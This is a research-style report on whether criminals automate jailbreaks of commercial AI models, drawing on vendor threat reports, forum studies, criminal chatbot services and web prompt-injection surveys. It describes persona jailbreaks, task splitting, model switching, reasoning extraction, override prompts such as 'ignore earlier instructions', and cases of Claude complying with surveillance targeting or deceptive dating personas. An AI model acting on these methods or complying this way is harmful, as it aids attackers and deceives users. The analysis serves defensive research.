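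The May 2026 report has the clearest description of how attackers jailbreak Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed attackers it calls UNC2814 telling the model to act as a senior security auditor or as an expert on the security of compiled programs. UNC2814 wanted help finding flaws in the firmware of devices such as TP-Link routers. Google calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking, a simple form of prompt injection". This is a loose use of "prompt injection", which usually means hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a document. UNC2814 gave the model its instructions directly.

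An appendix to the report matches the behaviour Google observed to techniques in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The only behaviour Google lists under "LLM Jailbreak" is giving the model an expert persona and a false story. MITRE's own grade does not separate this kind of jailbreak, the persona prompt, from other kinds.

An attacker-model loop could also have written such a prompt. But if someone had run a loop against Gemini, Google's logs would contain a series of rewrites of the same request, and Google does not report one.

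In the same report's discussion of attacks on AI systems, Google writes that in early 2026 threat actors had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" for bypassing the core security logic of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Google says attackers were instead tampering with the software around the models, such as code libraries and add-ons.

The finding is evidence that attackers didn't have a powerful new technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks did work, according to Google's own appendix, which describes attackers using personas to steer models past their guardrails. The finding also doesn't rule out a suffix search that worked on a few requests, because Google might not count that as a breakthrough.

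CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it* summarises Google's September 2026 report. It lists the main findings as attacks on the software that developers rely on, theft of companies' AI models, autonomous hacking and the use of stolen accounts. It also describes text that criminals planted in malware to deter AI scanners. The article doesn't mention attackers searching for jailbreaks, but it is short and could easily have left that out. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short post about the company's November report, presents the report as covering a shift to autonomous attacks, which is different from automated jailbreaking.

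### What Anthropic's cases show about refusals

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains 37 cases, excluding AI companies' attempts to copy Claude, and they range from espionage and election manipulation to missile design. The table sorts them by what the actor did about refusals and counts each case once.

| What the actor did about refusals | Cases | Which cases |
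|---|---|---|
| Used a false role to overcome one | 0 | – |
| Reworded the request or prompted again | 3 | Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic; election-manipulation platform in Malaysia; surveillance by Chinese police and state security |
| Split the work into pieces | 5 | Iranian spyware developer; missile builders in Yemen; three other weapons projects that Anthropic covers with a general statement |
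| Used a model with weaker safeguards | 2 | Research on chikungunya virus; research on bird flu |
| Needed to do little or nothing | 4 | Network of fake dating apps; grant application on orthopoxviruses; two projects on toxins |
| Met refusals, but Anthropic does not state the response | 2 | Chinese recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria; Iranian surveillance units |
| Not stated whether Claude refused or how the actor responded | 21 | All six cyber cases; seven influence operations; six surveillance or reconnaissance cases; two cases of procurement and intelligence gathering |

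The last row limits what the table can show, because Anthropic describes in detail how hackers used Claude to break into organisations but not how they got Claude to comply. Claude may never have refused in some of these cases, and in others the hackers may have used a jailbreak that Anthropic left out.

The empty first row is surprising after Google's reports. Several actors gave Claude a role, but Anthropic does not describe any of these roles as a way around a refusal, and some of them revealed the actor's purpose. One Chinese surveillance contractor told Claude to act as a public-opinion analyst serving the Chinese government. Another actor, who spoke no Arabic, had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert to check that messages to recruits in Syria sounded right. The developer of a Chinese anti-torpedo system had Claude play a hostile reviewer of a funding proposal. That developer also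 claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, a false identity like those Google describes, but Anthropic does not connect this claim to a refusal.

#### Splitting and rewording

Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian spyware developer's openly malicious requests. The developer then split each project into ordinary-looking web development tasks, and Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when those tasks came in later, smaller sessions. The results included a fake antivirus login page that sent stolen passwords to the developer.

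In Yemen, a group designing guided rockets and missiles concealed what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole plan. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group later test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to explain why.

Anthropic says in general terms that the actors in all four of its weapons-design cases split their work to hide its nature, but it mentions a specific refusal in only one case. Some of the actors in the other three may have split the work as a precaution.

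Automated methods such as GCG and PAIR keep the harmful request and search for text that makes the model accept it. An attacker who splits a task into smaller requests never sends the full request, so each piece may be something the model would do for any user.

Attackers who reworded a refused request sometimes accepted less than they had first asked for. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the actor switched to claims from anonymous sources. The same actor had Claude score radio staff on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the actor gave the weighting a neutral name and kept using it.

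In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a made-up dossier as material for political defamation, and the actor negotiated milder wording to keep building the platform. A human attacker can settle for a weaker version, whereas TAP discards drafts that drift from the original request.

The Chinese police and state security case is the clearest example of a refusal that did not last. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. When the actor prompted it again, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic does not say what the actor changed in the second attempt. It acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly and that, in a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

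#### Moving to a weaker model

In two of the biology cases, the actors got around refusals by switching models. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers, filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

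After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developer returned within days and improved the system. Before each new version went live, an automated test sent it prompts that Claude normally refuses. The version failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

The software responded to refusals automatically by sending the same request to a different model. This is not automated jailbreaking, because the software did not change the wording. For someone with access to several models, switching may be easier than finding a prompt that works on the strictest one.

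In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters on its stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class of models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them about experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. The safeguards did not stop the work but reduced the quality of the help, which Anthropic estimates was limited and mostly clerical.

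The Chinese AI company Zhipu made a similar choice when it tried to copy the hacking skills of American models. It began with Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards against cyber misuse, but gave up on that model when the safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

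Anthropic found malicious cyber activity only on versions of Claude other than Fable and Mythos. It attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce those two models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The choice of a Zhipu model suggests that some attackers also avoid better-protected models.

#### When the model does not refuse

Some actors had no refusals to overcome. A China-based company used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. The company's standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in the conversations showed that the company was deceiving its users for money. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

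In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The two toxin projects also went ahead largely unimpeded, so a jailbreak would have gained the scientists little. Anthropic says it designed its filter to keep novices from making known biological weapons, while these scientists were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

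### Automation with a different target

Several cases in these reports involve either thousands of prompts or software that revises its own work. These cases can look like automated jailbreaking, but whether they are depends on what the software was trying to change.

The North Korean hacking group APT45 automated its vulnerability research by sending Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, APT45 used them to analyse one publicly catalogued software flaw after another and to check whether exploit code worked. The thresholds that Mulla and colleagues used on Crucible would probably flag this activity. But the prompts differed in which flaw they asked about, and Google does not describe them as attempts to get past a refusal.

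Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose software was structured more like an attacker-model loop. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when one did, changed, rebuilt and retested it until none did. Chinese-speaking hackers ran a similar loop to write exploits. Their agents formed a theory about a weakness in a network device, wrote code to exploit it, tried the code on a lab copy of the device and kept editing until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

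Both loops resemble PAIR, but they targeted an antivirus product or a network device instead of a model's refusals. These groups evidently have the skill to build an attacker-model loop for jailbreaking, but Anthropic does not report that they built one.

Some malware sends prompts to a language model by itself. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025, prompts Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. One version was set to do this every hour, using the same built-in prompt each time.

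PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, is harder to classify because it contains a jailbreak. Its built-in prompt gives Gemini a harmless role to get past the safety filters, then asks it to work out where to tap on the screen. The malware sends a new description of the screen each time and presses what Gemini's answers specify. The attack on the phone is therefore automatic, but the persona is fixed, so under the test set out earlier, only the delivery of the jailbreak is automated.

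Other malware works without a jailbreak. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads a file and runs it. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers it unlikely that anyone would judge such a prompt malicious without knowing it came from malware. The developers in effect split their task so that Gemini received only a harmless part.

### Text that makes a model refuse

The criminal group UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, put text about biological and nuclear weapons into its malware's comments, which are notes that a computer ignores when it runs a program. Security companies increasingly use language models to inspect suspicious code, and IT Brief Australia reports that the group aimed to make these AI scanners fail or skip the analysis of the malicious code underneath.

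Unlike someone using a jailbreak, the group wanted the model to refuse, so that the scanner would stop before it reached the harmful part. Even if a program had written the text, this would not count as automated jailbreaking under the definition used here. The text's origin still matters, because text written by a program would show that criminals run automated searches against language models.

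The available descriptions suggest that people put the text together by hand. CTech reports that the group pasted weapon schematics into the comments, which sounds like copying existing material. Schematics are also readable, unlike the usual output of a suffix search. But neither account identifies who or what wrote the text, and a language model could have produced it on request.

According to an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), one piece of spyware begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and content chosen to trigger a model's safety policies. ESET, a security company, found a request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. Both texts are in ordinary language, and their purpose is obvious. In its November 2025 report,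 Google had already described FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program with built-in prompts against AI security tools.

Attackers would have some reason to automate this trick, because its effect is hard to predict. For *Adversarial deception*, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare took 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and added comments telling AI readers that the code was safe. Early results suggested that the comments mostly backfired. A larger analysis of 18,400 model calls showed that the effect depended on the class of model and on how much of the file consisted of comments. A criminal who wanted reliable results could likewise use a program to test many versions, but none of these accounts describes one doing so.

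### The search for Claude's hidden reasoning

Some of the largest automated campaigns in the reports came from AI companies that wanted to copy a rival's model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The most valuable training material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Google and Anthropic normally show users only a summary of it.

Most of this activity consists of repeating the same trick across many prompts. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The group's example is an instruction about which language the model should think in. The questions covered many kinds of tasks, probably because the attackers wanted training material on all of them.

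Alibaba's campaign against Claude was much larger. According to Anthropic, people linked to the company added the same prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. By the test set out earlier, the campaign automated the delivery of a prompt but not the search for one.

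One lab searched for techniques that would extract Claude's reasoning by sending it more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic does not say which lab did this. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority of the requests, but some worked, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

This case fits most of the definition of automated jailbreaking outside research. Anthropic had configured Claude to withhold its full reasoning. The lab tried many ways around that restriction and used the results to decide which ones to keep. It was not doing this to publish or report a weakness. The lab reached the "succeeding" stage on the ladder of use.

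The case is an imperfect example because the lab wanted Claude's reasoning as training data, not instructions for a cyberattack or a weapon. Its goal resembles that of the Crucible puzzles in which players extract a protected secret. The lab was also an AI developer and presumably employed people to test models, so its methods may be poor evidence of how an ordinary criminal would work.

Anthropic does not say how the lab came up with so many techniques. A program may have generated them, or people may have written a smaller set that a script combined and varied. The experiment most resembles a scan with a red-teaming toolkit. Nothing in Anthropic's account indicates a suffix search.

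## What do forums, criminal sellers and web pages contain?

Nearly all the jailbreaks that people openly share, sell or plant are readable prose. Researchers who have studied forums, criminal products and web pages report no adversarial suffixes in use and no seller who runs an automated search for jailbreaks. This is stronger evidence against the use of suffix search than against the use of attacker-model loops, because the loops also produce prose. The evidence also depends on the researchers' methods, and the largest survey of web pages used one that would miss most optimised strings.

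### Jailbreaks that users shared in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of shared jailbreaks. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' own labels.

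The researchers then sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording and described the 11 largest. All 11 consist of instructions in ordinary language. The earliest and most widespread group tells ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who does not have to follow OpenAI's rules. A more elaborate group adds other tricks, such as claiming that the model is in a special developer mode. Other groups set the request in a fictional world, declare the conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules, or ask for a second character who contradicts everything the first one says.

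These jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt and far longer than GCG's 20-token suffixes. Most were close in meaning to harmless prompts that ask ChatGPT to take part in a role-playing game.

Most of the people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active one posted 36 over 250 days. In the comments, users often discussed whether a prompt still worked. Together they were testing and refining prompts by hand, a process that an attacker-model loop completes in minutes.

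Small changes could be enough to make a prompt work again. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. When they then changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

The study shows that suffixes were not a popular kind of jailbreak in 2023, but it doesn't rule out that someone posted one. GCG was published in the middle of that year, so the last few months of the collection would have included any suffix that a user copied from the GCG paper and labelled as a jailbreak. Because a suffix shares almost no wording with other prompts, it would have ended up in one of the roughly 120 small groups that the study does not describe individually. Some users also kept their best material private. On Discord, people asked others not to repost certain prompts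 where companies might notice them, and one group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Another early study, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), classified existing jailbreaks and asked 92 people with varied expertise to write their own. The researchers then built a prototype that generated jailbreaks automatically. The automation came from them, not from the people whose prompts they had collected.

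### Forums and chat channels in 2025 and 2026

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected jailbreaks that appeared online between January and May 2025. Removing near-duplicates left 198, of which 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% from security forums. The paper also reports that 2,800 passed its filters and does not explain the difference, so the 198 may not be a representative sample.

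The researchers wrote software that rewrote each jailbreak in 71 ways, and they tested the rewrites on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2% of attempts produced harmful content. Rewrites that applied psychological pressure, such as appeals to authority or a sense of crisis, worked better than technical ones. The technical rewrites disguised the request, for example as computer code or a configuration file, so this result does not compare hand-written prompts with suffix search.

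Gasmi and colleagues describe GCG as a research method whose unnatural output makes it less representative of what online communities write. They don't report how many such strings their own collection contains. Their software first searched for posts containing security terms, and then a language model judged whether each post was relevant. A post explaining how to use a GCG suffix would probably have passed both steps, but a string of gibberish posted without comment might have failed the first.

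*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study of criminals' own discussions. It examined 97,895 threads from an archive of underground forums and chat channels, all of which mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. It found no notable discussion of "complex adversarial prompting". The paper does not define the phrase, but it would naturally include suffix search.

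Forum members did share jailbreaks for ChatGPT and other mainstream models. One user compared jailbreaking to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. This user advised others to start with an innocent subject and gradually lead the model towards the forbidden one, which is the manual form of Crescendo.

From late 2024, members complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Discussion then moved towards established jailbreaks for open-weight models, which do not change once downloaded. Anyone running such a model has the white-box access that GCG requires, but Hughes and colleagues describe these users sharing known prompts and do not mention anyone running a search.

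The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. They report that jailbreaking remained a major concern in 2026 and that the methods had become more elaborate as AI companies blocked the simpler ones. Their example is a setup that switches from one company's model to another's partway through an answer. This is more technical than a persona prompt, but a person devised it, and it involves no search for wording.

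The study could have missed a handful of threads about suffix search, but probably not a practice that was spreading. The team read about 3,200 threads closely. A language model had picked out most of these because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI, and only 600 came from random sampling. If 50 of the 97,895 threads had discussed suffix search, a random 600 would have included at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. However, one of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. These were not a purely random sample, but a random sample of that size would have contained about ten of the 50.

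The forums in the archive are open to anyone, so the study does not cover invitation-only groups. Hughes and colleagues argue that if criminals had found something valuable in private, related tools and services would usually have appeared for sale in public. This inference is reasonable for methods that criminals can profit from selling, but less so when a group wants to keep a working jailbreak to itself.

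### Trim's tutorial and scanning product

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim progressed from jailbreaking tips to a commercial product. Researchers at Cato Networks, the security company where Maor works, followed Trim's posts on a Russian-language cybercrime forum.

Trim joined the forum in March 2026 and introduced himself with a detailed guide to getting Claude Opus to write malware. The guide named six techniques, and those Maor describes are conversational. One begins with harmless professional questions so that the model takes the user for a legitimate auditor, a pretext state hackers have also used on Gemini. Another directs the model's attention to the structure of some code and away from its purpose. A third gives the model a false explanation for an interruption and then repeats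 the refused request in milder terms. Trim claimed the third worked 90% of the time, but Maor does not report testing it.

If Claude still refused, Trim's guide recommended several other models and, as a last resort, renting a powerful server to run an open-weight model with its refusals removed. As in some of Anthropic's cases, changing models was an alternative to finding a better prompt. Trim was not selling anything at this stage and said the aim was to earn the forum's trust.

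On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans websites for security weaknesses. Trim was advertising to criminals, although the name suggests authorised penetration testing. The product combines 14 conventional scanning tools with two AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 helps to follow up the most serious weaknesses, and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, writes reports on how to exploit them. Trim promised a report in under ten minutes, offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help make money from the product.

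This product automates the hacking of websites. It deals with Claude's refusals through a modified system prompt, which Trim said came from a leaked system prompt for Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Software sends the modified prompt to Claude, but Maor does not describe any program that generated it or compared it with alternatives. Maor writes that Trim had been refining the techniques since March but does not say how, and mentions no gradient search, attacker-model loop or red-teaming toolkit.

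Maor considers the leak very important, arguing that a system prompt is the main way to tell a model what it must not do. This seems overstated. Models refuse largely because of their training, which a leaked system prompt does not reveal, and Trim was using the text with a different model. The leaked prompt may have helped Trim write convincing instructions, but Maor gives no test showing that it made Claude more compliant.

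Maor dates the tutorial to 13 March, but Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March. Cato's date of 13 March is the better one to use, because Mascellino was reporting on Cato's research and could easily have swapped the digits. However, Maor places the June post "nearly three months" after the tutorial, which fits 31 March slightly better. On either date, Trim went from tutorial to product in roughly three months.

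Maor presents Trim as an early example of a wider trend. As evidence, Maor cites the immediate interest in the March post, including a technical reply from another member who confirmed that the methods worked. This shows that at least one other person was using similar prompts, but not how many criminals have followed Trim. It also doesn't show how well the product works, because the description of it comes from Trim's own advertisement.

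### Offers to sell jailbreaks

Other criminals sell the prompts themselves. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a short note dated 16 June, describes three posts from the days around the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

In one post, a forum member asked whether anyone had tried a jailbreak on the new models and said that channels and bots on the messaging app Telegram were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply. In another, posted the day before the release, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

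The third post is the most specific. On 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out, a Russian-speaking forum member claimed to have extracted its system prompt and got around its restrictions on security topics. According to the post, the member looked for gaps in the system prompt and wrote prompts to exploit them. The member shared a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file.

These posts show that people offer jailbreaks, but reveal little about how they found them. ZeroFox does not reproduce the prompts or report testing them. The Fable 5 post describes someone reading a document and writing around it, which sounds like manual work. The seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for almost every model could have been offering a few general role-play prompts, the output of a program, or nothing that worked.

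### Whose models criminal services resell

Many buyers never see a jailbreak prompt, because they pay for a chatbot that already has one built in. Most of the services that researchers have examined pass their customers' questions to someone else's model, though some claim to have their own AI.

This has been the usual arrangement since at least 2023. According to Hughes and colleagues, the 212 criminal services that Lin, Cui and colleagues studied that year for *Malla* (2024) depended on only eight underlying services. The security company Trend Micro at first found one criminal offer, WormGPT, that appeared to be a real language model trained on malicious data. By 2024 it was seeing a new trend of "jailbreak-as-a-service", in which sellers used complex prompts to get answers out of existing chatbots.

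Hughes and colleagues describe a 2024 forum post by sellers who said they had made a widely reported criminal chatbot. The sellers complained that the media had exaggerated their work, which amounted to an unrestricted chatbot built on a free model. They wrote that anyone could get the same or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT.

WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, but other sellers kept using the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* covers a version that went on sale in February 2025. Researchers at Cato Networks concluded that it was a wrapper, a thin layer of software around xAI's model Grok. The system prompt instructed Grok to play a character and bypass its guardrails.

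#### Kriminal

Kriminal is a more recent example that anyone can find through a search engine. A subscription costs between $12.99 and $99 a month and includes a chatbot without restrictions and features for writing exploits and investigating people. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that Kriminal is a jailbreak built on another company's model, which its advertising denies.

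ThreatDown looked at the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. The code names Grok as the main model for all conversations and lists Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for specialised tasks. Kriminal also offers Claude for long documents, though the code does not show how it gets access. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot to drop its persona and identify itself, it said it was Grok 4.

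SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* treats the code and the chatbot's answer as two independent lines of evidence. The code lists versions of Grok 3, which does not exactly match the chatbot's answer. Chatbots are often wrong about which version they are, and ThreatDown itself warns that operators can make a service give any answer they like. The code is more convincing, because it links to the pages where Kriminal's operators pay their suppliers, and the operators had no obvious reason to invent suppliers that they deny in their own advertising.

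The chatbot also revealed its system prompt, a single block of readable text that Kriminal adds to every request. The prompt gives the model the Kriminal persona and instructs it to ignore earlier instructions that would limit its answers. Kriminal therefore automates only the delivery of its jailbreak. The operators may have tried other versions first, but ThreatDown found no sign of a program that searches for new prompts.

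It is also unclear how many people use Kriminal. Its website claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but SecureWorld notes that nobody has verified these figures. If they are accurate, the average user has sent about eight messages.

#### Xanthorox

Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI that could write malware and phishing messages by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Its makers had connected these models to four open-source programs: two chat interfaces, a coding assistant and a framework that lets a model operate hacking tools. None of the four is designed to search for jailbreaks.

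Google says Xanthorox relies on jailbroken commercial models but does not explain how its makers jailbroke them, so the case is weak evidence about jailbreak methods, though it is good evidence about whose models the service used. Google has since disabled the accounts and projects it linked to the service.

Services like this need API keys, the codes that let software use a commercial model and determine who pays for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in stolen keys, which attackers often take from badly secured open-source AI tools. Trim also had a source of cheap keys and told readers they could buy one for $4. A stolen key doesn't stop the model from refusing requests, so sellers still need a jailbreak or a model that rarely refuses.

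#### The wider market

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market of wrappers, Telegram bots, packs of prewritten prompts, open-weight models, and stolen accounts and keys. Most services do not seem to have a model of their own. Current products under the WormGPT name share no code with the original WormGPT, and many smaller brands are short-lived scams or simple interfaces to public models.

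Rapid7, another security company, is more cautious than Google about Xanthorox, treating it as an ambitiously marketed newcomer whose abilities nobody has fully verified. It notes that some sellers at the top of the market claim to run models on their own equipment. These sellers would have the access and perhaps the hardware for a suffix search, but they could also retrain a model to stop refusing.

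Nothing in Rapid7's list is a program that finds jailbreaks. Customers buy either a finished prompt or a chatbot that already complies.

### Instructions planted in web pages

Web pages are another place to look for optimised strings, because people now plant instructions there for AI systems to read. This practice, called prompt injection, differs from jailbreaking because it aims to make a model abandon its user's task, often for one the model would do for anyone who asked. An optimised string could serve this purpose too, and it would be easy to hide because much of a web page's code never appears on the screen.

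*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public web archive, plus results from two search engines for internet-connected devices. It confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 were in the archive, or about eight for every million addresses searched there.

The instructions are simple and repetitive. The researchers grouped those with similar wording into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is a command for the model to ignore its earlier instructions and return random numbers. The table shows the instructions' apparent purposes. An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

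| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random or endless text |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not reuse this page or train on it |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
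| Extract secrets | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions |

Many of the people who put these instructions on web pages are not criminals. Site operators themselves added about 81% of the instructions in the web archive, and some were trying to keep AI companies from collecting their content. About 70% of all the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display.

The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept the structure that distinguishes comments and headings from the main text.

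The paper labels 43% of the instructions as using jailbreak-style language, meaning wording that tells a model to drop its restrictions. The label describes readable text and doesn't show whether a program produced it.

The survey cannot show whether anyone plants optimised strings, because the researchers searched for 3,963 readable phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore what it has been told. A page containing only gibberish would not have matched any. The researchers considered checking perplexity as well, but decided it would take too much computing power for more than a billion pages.

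They would have been more likely to find an optimised string if someone had attached it to a readable instruction. For each match, they extracted up to 1,000 characters of surrounding text and checked by hand whether it was addressed to an AI system. They describe no optimised strings among the instructions they confirmed.

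## Which public tools have attackers taken up?

Attackers have used several public AI programs in real intrusions, but those in the documented cases either hack computer systems or manage accounts on AI services. None of these cases shows an attacker using GCG, nanoGCG, garak, PyRIT or promptfoo. Anyone can download those five for free, and garak and promptfoo have more followers on the code-sharing site GitHub than CyberStrikeAI, a hacking framework whose owner withdrew it after criminals abused it.

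### Repository figures for the jailbreak tools

GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or fork it to make their own copy. Package registries, which distribute finished releases, count downloads.

The smallest of these projects is nanoGCG, a lightweight version of the GCG search from Gray Swan, an AI security company whose founding team includes some of GCG's inventors. Gray Swan's *nanoGCG* (2024) says the release makes the attack "more accessible than ever". In late April 2026, depscope.dev, a site that tracks software packages, recorded only 240 downloads a week.

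The table compares nanoGCG with the three toolkits. The figures for promptfoo and garak come from the pages *promptfoo/promptfoo* and *NVIDIA/garak* on Trendshift, a site that tracks GitHub projects, except for promptfoo's downloads, which come from the package index ecosyste.ms. PyRIT's stars, forks and activity come from the repository index pt-edge, and its downloads come from depscope.dev's page on *PyRIT*. The table omits the code that Zou and colleagues released with the GCG paper, for lack of dated figures.

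| Tool | Stars | Forks | Downloads | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGCG | 330 (late April 2026) | 79 (late April 2026) | 240 a week (late April 2026) | Last release in February 2025, last change to the code in May 2025 |
| PyRIT | 3,546 (6 April 2026) | 690 (6 April 2026) | 15,813 a week (17 April 2026) | 7 changes in 30 days |
| garak | 10,000 (16 November 2026) | 1,500 (16 November 2026) | No figure | 45 accepted contributions in 61 days |
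| promptfoo | 26,800 (5 November 2026) | 2,800 (5 November 2026) | 415,776 in a month (1 June 2026) | 985 accepted contributions in 61 days |

The dates differ by up to seven months, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Downloads can be compared more closely for April 2026, when PyRIT had about 66 times as many as nanoGCG, and promptfoo about 950 times as many. The security company Socket put those promptfoo downloads at 228,000 a week on its page for the tool. Developers also use promptfoo to compare prompts and models, so much of its use is unrelated to attacks.

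nanoGCG is also ageing. It does not accept recent versions of the library that it uses to load models, so a user may have to modify it before attacking a newer open-weight model. Someone has adapted it for professional testers, however. In December 2025 the Python package registry PyPI listed a version for red-teaming deployed systems. Its author used an email address at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

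The nanoGCG figures probably understate interest in suffix search. Researchers can copy code from GitHub, which the registry does not count as a download, or write the algorithm themselves from the GCG paper. They can also get it as part of a larger tool. A December 2024 copy of NVIDIA's documentation for garak lists a probe that appends adversarial suffixes and another, described as a prototype, in which a small language model attacks the target and reacts to its replies. Someone who installed garak then would have received both, perhaps without ever using them.

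### Why the counts cannot identify attackers

If ten criminal groups had installed PyRIT in the same week of April, they would have added ten downloads to a total of nearly 16,000. A group could also install a tool once and share it internally, or fork it from an account that looks like any other developer's.

Many downloads are automated. When a company's automatic tests include promptfoo, a fresh test machine may download the package for each run. Some counters include this traffic by default, as shown on pepy.tech's page for *pygenai-security*, an unrelated security package.

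Automated traffic is a likely reason for the large swings in promptfoo's downloads. Socket's figure of 228,000 a week dates from late April 2026. By mid-June, the security company Snyk reported 66,454, about 70% fewer. Most of promptfoo's users are unlikely to have left in under two months while the project was still growing on GitHub. The drop could also have come from a few companies changing how they run their tests, or from differences in how the two sites count downloads.

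Tracking sites also differ on simpler figures. Trendshift counted about 1,500 forks of garak in mid-November and HelloGitHub counted about 2,000 in early December, though at the rate Trendshift recorded, the project would have gained fewer than 100 in between. pt-edge lists no downloads for PyRIT because it has not matched the repository to its package, which people were downloading more than 15,000 times a week. It also lists PyRIT under a former address, so its star and fork counts may be out of date.

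People can also inflate stars and forks. LFX Insights' *Nemo Guardrails*, a Linux Foundation page about a different AI security project, warns that fork counts can be artificially high and that stars may reflect things other than interest.

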